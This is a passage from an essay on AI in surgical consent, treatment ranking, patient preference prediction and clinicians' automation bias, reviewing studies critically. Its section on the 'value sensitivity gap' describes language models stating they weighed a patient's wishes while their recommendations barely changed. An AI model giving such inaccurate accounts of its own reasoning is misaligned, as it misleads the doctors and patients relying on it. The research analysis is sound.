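The words were identical, and the third group had also read that Robin could use the app for two weeks, while the doctors had ten minutes on the morning of surgery. So the drop in satisfaction must come mostly from people's views about who or what was talking. Those views might soften with experience, but Donner (2025) reports that patients in a study of a chatbot for hip replacement still strongly preferred a doctor to lead the consent process.

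The high figures for validity are weaker evidence than they look, because a majority may call consent valid when a court would not. Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues mention earlier research in which ordinary people judged consent mainly by whether the person was able to decide, and less by whether she had been well informed.

### Checking that the patient has understood

People scroll to the bottom of digital forms and press "agree", and they might treat a chatbot the same way. Allen, Earp and colleagues suggest adding attention checks and follow-up questions. Chatbots do not reliably do this on their own. Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about six cancer operations in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*. Only one answer, from ChatGPT, checked the reader's understanding or invited questions.

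Software can write a quiz on a consent form. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a review, describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the consent forms of cancer trials. Human annotators agreed with its answers more than 85 per cent of the time, and it made mistakes when it went beyond the text of the form. A quiz can also teach. In teach-back, a patient explains the operation in her own words and the clinician corrects what she gets wrong. Koliou and colleagues cite three studies of teach-back or similar methods, all of which improved comprehension.

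Suppose the elderly woman with the gangrenous foot takes the chatbot's quiz. She correctly answers that untreated gangrene can spread and kill the patient. She also knows the risks of surgery, and scores ten out of ten. But she thinks her own foot is only dirty. Questions about the facts will not reveal this failure of appreciation.

Software can detect some failures of appreciation, in which a patient doesn't accept that her diagnosis applies to her. A chatbot could ask a patient who has been offered a foot operation, "What do you think will happen to *your* foot if you don't have the operation?" If she types "Nothing, it just needs a wash", a language model should easily detect the conflict with her diagnosis. A hospital that uses such a tool should therefore have it ask this kind of question, and should not accept a mark out of ten as evidence of capacity.

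It is harder to decide what her answer means. She may be deluded, she may be frightened and putting on a brave face, or another doctor may have told her last week that it was only a sore. Ordinary optimism can look similar. A healthy man who says that a one-in-a-hundred complication "won't happen to me" will probably be right, and he appreciates the risk well enough if he accepts that he could be the exception. Telling these cases apart is the capacity assessment itself. The chatbot can report her answer, but a clinician needs to follow it up.

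The perfect score could even do harm. If the woman agreed to the operation, her record would include a certificate of understanding, which few patients have today, and her surgeon would have less reason to ask the question that exposes the problem.

### Helping the patient reason

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, want language models to help patients make decisions as well as give them facts. People who buy a house talk to relatives and hire a lawyer, and nobody thinks this makes the decision less their own. On their view such help, which they call scaffolding, is part of what makes a decision autonomous. A patient who says she values "quality of life" may not know what that implies about losing a leg to gain two years. A chatbot could help her make the value precise and see which treatment fits it. She and her doctor would first discuss her goals. She would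 then talk to the chatbot, which would write a report on her questions and apparent misunderstandings. The doctor would discuss these with her before confirming her consent.

The first premise, that people need other people's knowledge to decide well, is hard to deny, and one can accept it without agreeing that this help is part of autonomy itself. But some of the research that Allen, Levy and Wilkinson cite for it also points to a risk. People rate their own understanding of a subject more highly when they believe that experts understand it and that they can consult those experts. Access to expertise therefore makes people more confident in their understanding without necessarily improving it, so a patient with a knowledgeable chatbot on her phone may feel better informed than she is.

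Their other main premise is that the chatbot can make her values precise without replacing them. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because patients often don't arrive knowing how many years of life they would trade for independence, and work it out partly by making the choice. If the chatbot asks about survival before walking, or keeps returning to one of them, it may push her towards a particular answer. She may also defer to it because it is a computer. The objection applies equally to doctors, who also steer patients, and whose steering is harder to audit. But one badly framed question in a chatbot would reach every patient in the country who used it.

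Steering by the chatbot would be difficult to measure. If patients who use it choose differently from those who don't, it may have pushed them or helped them understand their options. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson therefore propose looking at how each patient made her decision: whether it fits the values she expressed earlier, whether it is stable, what she remembers, whether she felt it was hers, and whether she can explain it. This would be much better than counting signatures, but a patient whose values the chatbot had shaped might pass every test. The most useful safeguard is probably to record what a patient cares about before the chatbot asks her anything.

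One of the paper's signs of success, that well-supported patients will choose complex treatments more often, looks doubtful. Good support might have that effect, but so could software designed to favor treatments that earn the hospital more, and the paper itself warns that commercial interests could influence the design.

### Noticing pressure or doubt

In the sample conversation with Consent-GPT, Jane says that she is no longer sure about being sterilised but does not want to upset her partner. The chatbot replies that the decision should be mainly about her, suggests that she discuss it thoroughly with her partner, reminds her that other contraceptives exist, and adds that she could see a doctor or counsellor. Suggesting that she discuss it with her partner is poor advice if he is bullying her into the operation, and the chatbot never asks what happens when he is upset. It also cannot detect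 whether he is sitting next to her or typing the messages himself.

A busy junior doctor might be no better than an app at checking that consent is voluntary. Allen, Earp and colleagues say that junior doctors rarely do more than ask whether the patient is happy to proceed, and leave serious doubts about pressure or capacity to the surgeon. A patient may also tell an app late at night what she would never say in a ten-minute appointment with her partner in the room. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson note that patients hold back questions they think are trivial, and expect that more patients might refuse treatment if they could do so without facing a doctor. If so, a rise in refusals with an app could mean that patients felt less pressure to agree.

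Patients may tell a chatbot more than they tell a doctor, but a text-based program cannot detect that a patient is crying, or that she took forty minutes to answer because she fell asleep. Cameras and microphones might help eventually. For now, it would be sensible to stop the process whenever the patient mentions another person's wishes or shows any sign of confusion, and have a clinician see her alone. This would cause many false alarms, since most people consider their partners when they make a decision like Jane's, and a hospital that delegates to save time will be tempted to require stronger signs before calling in a clinician.

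Restricting the app to patients who have capacity is also difficult, because someone has to establish capacity at the start and the patient may later lose it. A patient who discussed her operation sensibly with the app two weeks ago may be delirious on the morning of surgery, and the transcript of that conversation won't show the change.

### Accepting the authorisation

The last task looks the simplest, since the patient taps a button and the software records her consent. Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues observe that on many philosophical accounts AI cannot really "take" consent, because it cannot bear moral responsibility. Software can still record consent, as a paper form does, because the patient is giving permission to the surgeon. The surgeon must know what she agreed to, and someone must still be able to hear her say no. Mrs Candura withdrew her consent on the morning of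 the operation. Even if she had given it through an app two weeks earlier, she would still have needed a person in the hospital with the power to stop the operation.

Allen, Earp and colleagues would keep the surgeon responsible for all of this, with the software's developers sharing liability for its faults. They concede that a junior doctor is supposed to recognise when a task is beyond her and ask for help, and is answerable if she doesn't, whereas a language model cannot assess its own abilities or answer for its mistakes in that way. The surgeon would therefore have to check what the chatbot said and make sure that the patient understands it. They admit that nobody knows how long this would take, and if it takes as long as the conversation it replaces, there is little point in delegating.

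Courts and professional bodies disagree about whether a surgeon may delegate the consent conversation even to another person. Allen, Earp and colleagues describe *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), in which the neurosurgeon Steven Toms left part of the process, including the signing of the form, to his physician assistant, who did not record which surgical approach the patient had chosen. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the surgeon had to inform the patient himself. Under that ruling, even a perfect explanation from the assistant would not have been enough, and one from a chatbot could hardly count for more. A chatbot could help the patient prepare, but the surgeon would still have to hold the conversation.

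The ruling fits poorly with Faden and Beauchamp's idea of consent as authorisation, since a patient can freely authorise an operation that only an assistant has explained to her. It is easier to defend as a way of ensuring that the surgeon has spoken to the patient at least once.

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, lets doctors delegate parts of the consent process on certain conditions. Before delegating, a doctor should consider how complex the information is, how uncertain the outcome is, whether the patient already trusts the doctor or the delegate, whether her condition is unusual, and what worries she is likely to have. The delegate must be trained, know the procedure and its alternatives, and be able to discuss them properly with the patient. The doctor who provides the treatment remains responsible for making sure that the patient had the information, time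 and support she needed, and that she consented.

A good chatbot might meet the conditions about knowledge and dialogue. But the guidance also requires that the delegate "feels competent" and "understands and agrees" to refer back when necessary, conditions plainly written with a person in mind. A British surgeon who uses Consent-GPT would be safer treating it as an elaborate leaflet that patients read before they talk to someone. The guidance also gives her a reason not to rely on it for the patients at issue here, since doubt about whether a patient can decide is a very clear example of a concern to anticipate before delegating.

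## Recommendations, patients' values and predictions of what a patient would want

Before a patient can consent to an operation, somebody has to recommend it, and software now makes recommendations too. A patient with capacity can compare the recommendation with what she wants and turn it down. If she lacks capacity, somebody else has to work out what she would have wanted, and researchers are building software to predict that.

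### The values inside a ranking

Suppose the woman with the gangrenous foot has capacity and can choose between an amputation and a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue. A program predicts (these figures are invented) that after the amputation she has an 80 per cent chance of being alive in two years and a 30 per cent chance of being able to walk. After the smaller operation, the chances are 60 and 55 per cent. To rank the operations, the program has to turn each pair of figures into one score. The simplest way is a weighted average:

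score = *w* × chance of survival + (1 − *w*) × chance of walking

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much survival matters compared with walking.

| Weight on survival | Amputation | Smaller operation | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 60 | Amputation |
| 0.7 | 65 | 58.5 | Amputation |
| 0.4 | 50 | 57 | Smaller operation |

The ranking reverses when *w* falls below about 0.56, even though the predictions stay the same. Better medical data could improve the four predictions but could not show which weight is right for this woman. A program that ranks treatments by survival alone still relies on a choice of weight, because it sets *w* to 1.

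Many patients would want a much lower weight. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a survey of seriously ill patients in which most would refuse treatment if they were going to survive with severe physical or cognitive impairment. In another study, most such patients rated needing a breathing tube or a feeding tube to live as equal to or worse than death.

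Rosalind McDougall made this problem well known in 2019 with the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments. She argued that if developers fix the values in such a program and nobody can see them, medicine risks returning to paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor determining what is best for the patient. She proposed "value-flexible" software, which would record what the patient cares about and rank the treatments accordingly. With such software, the woman in the earlier example would set *w* herself.

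Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. Watson only advised, and the doctor and patient could ignore it. This is true, but a patient can object to the weight only if she knows it exists. Debrabander and Mertes later pointed out that the way a program presents its results can also affect how autonomously a patient decides. Letting her set *w* may therefore not be enough, because she may choose differently if the screen shows a 20 per cent chance of dying instead of an 80 per cent chance of surviving, or if it shows only the top-ranked treatment.

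Bjerring and Busch (2021) raised a different worry about programs whose workings nobody can explain. If such a program were more accurate than doctors, doctors might be obliged to rely on it. But they could not tell a patient why it recommended one treatment over another, so she could not make an informed choice. In *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, Zhang and Zhang (2023) similarly ask how a doctor who does not understand a treatment plan could convince a patient of it. They add that even a full mathematical explanation might not help, because the program finds statistical correlations rather than medical causes.

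This objection is more convincing for rankings than for predictions. Patients take drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and a woman can sensibly choose between two operations if she knows the odds are reliable, even if nobody can explain how the program calculated them. But if the program gives her only a ranking, she cannot tell whether it ranked amputation first because of the odds or because of how it weighted the outcomes. A hospital that cannot explain the predictions can still show them to her separately from the weighting.

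### Telling a language model what the patient wants

Language models do not contain an explicit weight like *w*, so researchers must infer a model's leanings from what it recommends. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases drawn from the records of American Medicaid patients. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model recommended a treatment and rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

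When the case included no preferences, ratings averaged 3.5 for GPT-5.2, 3 for DeepSeek-R1, and 2 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. A patient who says nothing about her values may therefore get more aggressive advice in one hospital than in another only because the hospitals bought different software.

Basu then added a sentence in which the patient stated a preference, such as for quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of 4, or 13 to 27 per cent of the maximum (the paper also gives "3% to 7%", which does not fit its own figures). DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the preference implied, but Gemini's did so only 62.5 per cent of the time. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning about the case made its recommendations slightly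 less responsive to those values.

Basu regards the small shifts as a form of misalignment. That may be too harsh, because a patient with chest discomfort who dislikes medical treatment may still need much the same tests as anyone else. The study was also a pilot with two cases, each run once, and it relied on the models' ratings of themselves. A firmer conclusion is that a model's statement that it considered the patient's wishes is almost no evidence that it did, since the models produced such statements whether or not their advice changed. A doctor would learn more by entering the opposite preference and checking whether the recommendation changes.

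### What patients think of the idea

Software can also show each outcome separately. In Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, the proposed tool showed how different antidepressants would probably affect a fictional patient's depression and her other conditions. She and her GP would weigh these effects themselves. The researchers interviewed 18 people from the West Midlands who had several long-term conditions.

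Many found the tool useful, and some thought it would remind doctors of things they might miss, such as a patient's kidney trouble. But patients have more to understand if they must weigh the options themselves. A 71-year-old man asked what "HbA1c" meant (a measure of blood sugar), and several people doubted that a ten-minute appointment would be long enough. Others suggested sending patients the results in advance.

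The same man wondered whether doctors would feel pressured to follow the algorithm, and feared that it would overlook a patient's social and psychological circumstances. Others asked whether drug companies had influenced the tool, or whether the health service wanted it mainly to save money. These are sensible questions about whose values the software reflects, because even when a tool lists several outcomes, somebody has chosen which ones to list.

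The participants wanted software to support doctors' judgement rather than replace it. However, they were reacting to a PDF in early 2024 and had never used the tool in an appointment. The study also excluded people who lacked the capacity to consent to taking part.

### Who decides for a patient who cannot

When a patient is found to lack capacity, doctors usually look first for an advance directive, in which she wrote down her wishes while she still had capacity. If none applies, a surrogate decides, and if there is no surrogate, the doctors act in the patient's best interests. TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) gives roughly this order, though the order varies between countries. In England, relatives have no general power to decide unless the patient or a court appointed them, although doctors should normally consult them. In Singapore, doctors deciding about resuscitation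 do not have to follow a surrogate's decision, even if the patient legally appointed that surrogate.

Surrogates are supposed to disregard their own preferences. In many countries they have to use substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides into two parts: the surrogate asks what the patient would have decided in this situation if she had capacity, and then makes that decision. If Mrs Candura had fallen into a coma in May 1978, her daughter would have had to set aside her own wish for the operation and ask what her mother would have decided. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate instead asks what would be best for the patient overall.

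Surrogates often have little evidence of what a patient would want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. For example, a woman who wrote "no heroic measures" may have been thinking of a ventilator and not of losing a foot.

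In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that even close relatives rarely do better. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which seems too pessimistic if chance means tossing a coin. But a stranger who always guessed the most common answer might do nearly as well as a close relative.

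Predicting what a patient would want is hard partly because preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Even a perfect record of what a patient said last year would therefore sometimes misstate what the patient wants now, and neither a surrogate nor a program could be right every time.

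### Predicting from other people's answers

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a preference predictor in 2014, before hospitals could have used language models for this. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and about which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then learn which characteristics go with which answers. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her characteristics, and the model would estimate the probability that she would have wanted a particular treatment.

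Many such models multiply odds. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 60 per cent of the people surveyed would accept an amputation that would probably leave them in a nursing home. The odds of accepting are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If being over 75 halves the odds, and having cared for a relative in a nursing home multiplies them by 0.8, the odds for a patient with both characteristics are 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Her probability of accepting is 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5 per cent, so the model predicts that she would refuse.

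The prediction would be wrong about her if she were among the 37.5 per cent of similar people who would accept. Critics also objected that even a correct prediction would not respect her as an individual, since it would rest on her age and experience rather than her own reasons.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet this objection. They proposed fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further, on a smaller set of text from the patient. This might include her emails, blog posts, social media activity, medical records, and answers to questionnaires and interviews about her values. Doctors or relatives could then describe her present condition to the model and ask what she would have wanted.

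Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* of how the model could support its prediction. It might cite a 1990 email in which a patient called John wrote that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, and that he would never want to be kept alive like that himself. John's relatives, who may never have seen the email, could then judge how much a remark from 1990 ought to count.

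### How accurate the predictors are

The largest direct test used survey answers rather than patients' own writing. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on information that hospitals usually have, and one on fuller information about the person's preferences. The most accurate model was right 70.6 per cent of the time. All three models predicted a person's wishes better than the person's partner did.

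Beating partners on the same question is an achievement, but an accuracy of 70.6 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people wanted CPR. If 65 per cent did, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time but wrong about everyone who wanted to refuse.

Other researchers have tested whether a language model can learn a person's preferences from a few earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, cost and effects on health. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, it predicted 20 others with 70.5 per cent accuracy. With five earlier answers, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. In a later study of kidney transplants, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team found 75.5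 per cent accuracy after one earlier answer and 80 per cent after five.

Both studies used synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from statistical patterns in real patients' choices. These answers are probably tidier than a frightened person's would be. Results with real people's answers have been less encouraging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models given 20 of a person's judgements about who should receive a kidney predicted that person's other judgements little better than they did without them. A small neural network trained on the same 20 answers reached about 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the test, so the answers contained useful information that the language models did not use. However, the judgements were about how to treat other people, and the language models were given the answers in their instructions rather than fine-tuned on them.

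The highest figure, 86.7 per cent agreement, comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). In Singapore, 15 people told a program based on GPT-4o about their goals and what they would put up with to live longer. They then considered five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. For each, they said whether they wanted CPR, read the program's answer and reasons, and said whether they agreed with the answer. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases.

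That figure counts cases where the program persuaded people as well as cases where it predicted their choices. In nine of the 65 cases, the program recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person accepted its answer. According to the paper's table of decisions, the program matched people's own first choices in only 56 of the 75 cases (75 per cent). Always giving the group's most common answer to each situation would have matched 53. Nobody would know those answers in advance, but a survey could supply them. In a sample this small, the personal information made almost no visible difference. NUS Medicine's page about developing the idea further, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, gives the 86.7 per cent figure without this qualification.

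Earp and colleagues also rely partly on a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85 per cent as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the 85 per cent is relative to people's own consistency, so the simulations' accuracy was lower. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the simulations would be right about 68 per cent of the time, the usual figure for surrogates.

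Nobody appears to have published a test of the full proposal, which is to fine-tune a language model on a real patient's writing and ask it about her medical treatment. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they were still working on a prototype. For now, the evidence suggests that software can match surrogates and perhaps do slightly better.

### A prediction is not a choice

Some critics would object even to a perfect predictor. Marco Annoni has argued that respecting someone's autonomy involves more than giving her what she prefers. On such a view, it matters that people make their own decisions, and a program that correctly predicts a patient's decision does not enable her to make it. Faden and Beauchamp's idea of consent as authorisation leads to the same conclusion, because predicting that a woman would have authorised an operation is not the same as her authorising it.

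Earp and colleagues reply that the predictor has a narrower purpose. If a man is in a coma with a poor chance of recovery, it helps his family to know whether he would have wanted treatment, even if nobody can say why. That limited claim seems right. Hospitals rely every day on guesses such as a daughter's view of what her father would want, although her guess is not his choice either. Unlike the program, she has the authority to decide, particularly if he appointed her. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat a prediction as consent, but it is not a reason to keep the prediction from her.

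There is also some doubt about what the program should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Ben Schwan, that it should look for the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be the one the patient would have chosen. They give the example of a patient whose terror of needles stopped him accepting drugs through a drip. They think doctors should not withhold the drugs for that reason once he is incapacitated.

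Designing the predictor to correct people's choices is humane, but it makes the predictor harder to test and to trust. The tests so far compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so this kind of predictor would sometimes fail them by design. Somebody would also have to decide which preferences are deep values and which are mere fears, and Mrs Candura's horror of nursing homes could be either. If the developers made that decision and hid it inside the program, they would bring back the problem McDougall described.

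### Patients who never agreed to it

A patient may not have wanted a program to read her emails, or to have any part in the decision. Earp and colleagues would ideally ask her permission while she still had capacity, and would respect a refusal to let the program use particular kinds of data. A hospital could also run the program on its own computers to keep the data in the building. If the patient had never been asked, a surrogate might give permission for her, or the program might use only what she had made public.

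People write public posts for many reasons and seldom expect a doctor to use them after a stroke, though such posts may seem the least intrusive source. Asking a surrogate for permission is awkward too, because the program is meant to help when the surrogate does not know what the patient wanted. Pruski, Rollings and Withers (2026), in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, asked 21 people in focus groups whether AI would raise further problems when they consented on someone else's behalf. They found no problems beyond the concerns people already had about AI in their own care, but the question was about healthcare AI in general, not programs that read a patient's emails.

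Another critic, Heidi Mertes, asks why anyone should build such an elaborate system when patients could write advance directives instead. A patient organised enough to authorise a predictor could presumably write a directive. Earp and colleagues answer that health services have promoted directives for decades with little success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning affects end-of-life decisions.

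Ballantyne and Style suggest an approach that might satisfy both sides. The predictor could draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity, and she could correct it. If it wrongly predicted that she would accept life in a nursing home, she could cross that out. The finished document would be her own choice, and nobody would need to trust the program's accuracy after she lost capacity. She might still accept a persuasive draft too readily, as some people did in the Singapore study, but she would have time to change her mind.

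### Misleading text

People present themselves selectively on social media, and a man who posts cheerful pictures of himself running marathons has not said that he would rather die than use a wheelchair. Earp and colleagues accept this and suggest interviews and medical records as additional or alternative sources. They also point out that people may misrepresent themselves when they plan their care, for example by sounding more religious or devoted to their families than they are.

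Medical records are also biased. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A program trained on those records might predict that a Black patient wants every possible treatment, when the choices of earlier patients like her mainly reflected a fear that doctors would give up on them too soon. Such records also tend to contain less information about the preferences of marginalised patients, so the program may have the least information about the people whose wishes doctors are already most likely to miss.

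*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that nobody needs a prediction if the patient's writing contains good evidence of what she wanted, and that the prediction has no reliable basis if it doesn't. The first half of this argument fits John's email very well, because a search program could find the email and his family could read it themselves.

The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of many weak clues. Thousands of a woman's messages might together show that she values independence above everything else, even if no single message does. Tests so far give little sign that a model can combine such clues reliably. Even a model that could do so might miss the circumstances of the decision. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing proposals for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, and uses the example of sudden severe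 brain injury, when families must decide quickly.

### Surrogates who give in

A wife who believes that her husband would refuse a ventilator may find it hard to insist on this if a program displays "82 per cent likely to accept". Several critics worry that families might feel they had to prove the program wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that a family could choose not to see the prediction unless the patient had wanted it used. They also want hospitals to explain that the prediction is only one piece of evidence.

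A disagreement with the program might be useful. If it predicted that Mrs Candura would refuse, her daughter would have to ask herself whether she was speaking for her mother or for herself. But a confident daughter who was right might also back down. In the Singapore study, when the program contradicted a choice people had just made for themselves, they accepted its answer in 9 of 19 cases. Some may have found its reasons good. Still, people who defer to the program about their own wishes will probably defer at least as easily about someone else's.

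Earp and colleagues hope that the predictor will relieve surrogates, who often find these decisions very distressing, by making them feel less alone with the responsibility. This benefit is hard to separate from the danger. A prediction comforts a surrogate partly by letting her feel that the decision was not entirely hers, and the more she feels that, the less likely she may be to question the prediction.

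### Evidence, tie-breaker or decision

Most supporters want the prediction to serve as evidence. Under Earp and colleagues' proposal, surrogates and clinicians stay responsible for the decision. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author, told the medical journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that people could give the prediction "some weight" without following it blindly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* likewise treats predictions as one component of a decision.

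Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictions from impersonal data could help doctors make best-interests decisions more accurately, consistently and quickly, even if such predictions have no place in substituted judgement. This proposal avoids the objection that a program's output is being passed off as the patient's own view. In England, though, doctors judging best interests must consider the patient's past wishes and values, so the two uses would overlap a good deal.

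Settling disputes is a more demanding role. Nikola Biller-Andorno and her co-authors argue that a predictor should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgement or resolve disagreements between them. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a surrogate is right 68 per cent of the time, a program is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree about a yes-or-no question, they are right about 83 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the program is right 52 per cent of the time and the surrogate 48 per cent. At this level of accuracy, a program that agrees with a surrogate gives her good reason to be more confident, but a program that contradicts her gives almost no reason to overrule her. (If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is worth less.)

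Some participants in Singapore thought the program could be given more power, either as a legal proxy that defended their wishes if their relatives quarrelled or as a proxy whose decisions a person would have to approve. The appeal is understandable, since six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Sim and colleagues prefer a program that acts as the patient's advocate, learning her preferences over time and representing them in discussions about her care.

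Patients without a surrogate have the most to gain from a predictor, but they are also the patients for whom a prediction meant only as evidence could most easily become the decision. If a woman arrives unconscious, with no relatives and no directive, her doctors may know nothing about her wishes except what the program predicts. They would still have to decide in her best interests. But if the program gave a 70 per cent chance that she would refuse an amputation, nobody in the room would know her well enough to say that she belonged to the other 30 per cent.

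## Whether a clinician's review catches the system's errors

A clinician's review protects the patient from a program's mistake only if she has time to check the output properly, notices that something may be wrong, knows the right answer, and is free to overrule the program. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she has time to check 70 per cent of the outputs properly and notices half of the mistakes in them. If she knows the right answer to 80 per cent of those, and feels free to act on it 90 per cent of the time, she will correct 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 of the program's mistakes, or about 25 per cent. The other 75 per cent will reach patients even though a conscientious doctor signed off every output.

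Duke Health's *Comment* describes a similar list by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They think a reviewer needs time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. They want hospitals to provide for these from the day they buy the software rather than rely on each doctor's vigilance.

### Noticing the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine missed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she accepts a program's diagnosis even though the blood tests contradict it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a fracture because the program did not flag it.

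Researchers in Pakistan tested the first kind in the summer of 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of them got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know the physicians' groups scored their diagnostic reasoning. The average was 84.9 per cent with unaltered recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1 per cent in the other.

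All of these physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They did not have to look at ChatGPT's answers, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 per cent did. The averages seem to cover all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores in the three cases without them, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points.

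The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but it had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from losing good help rather than from being misled. Other studies suggest that bad advice does mislead doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were with no advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues also found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that adding a visual explanation to each recommendation did not solve the problem.

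Newer models have not eliminated automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of six cases. Physicians who saw warnings about how reliable each answer was scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. The true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points, but the result suggests that the unwarned physicians missed errors they could have caught.

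A wrong answer is even harder to notice when it comes with references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a program's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases, however, the physician was right at first and the program was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the program, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

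The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers looked well supported. Still, doctors usually use citations to check answers, and here they seem to have accepted the presence of a citation instead of checking. The cited passage might concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the claim.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's content into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. But the researchers planted no errors, and the notes would also have looked alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

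### Knowing better

Experience helps less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

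| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

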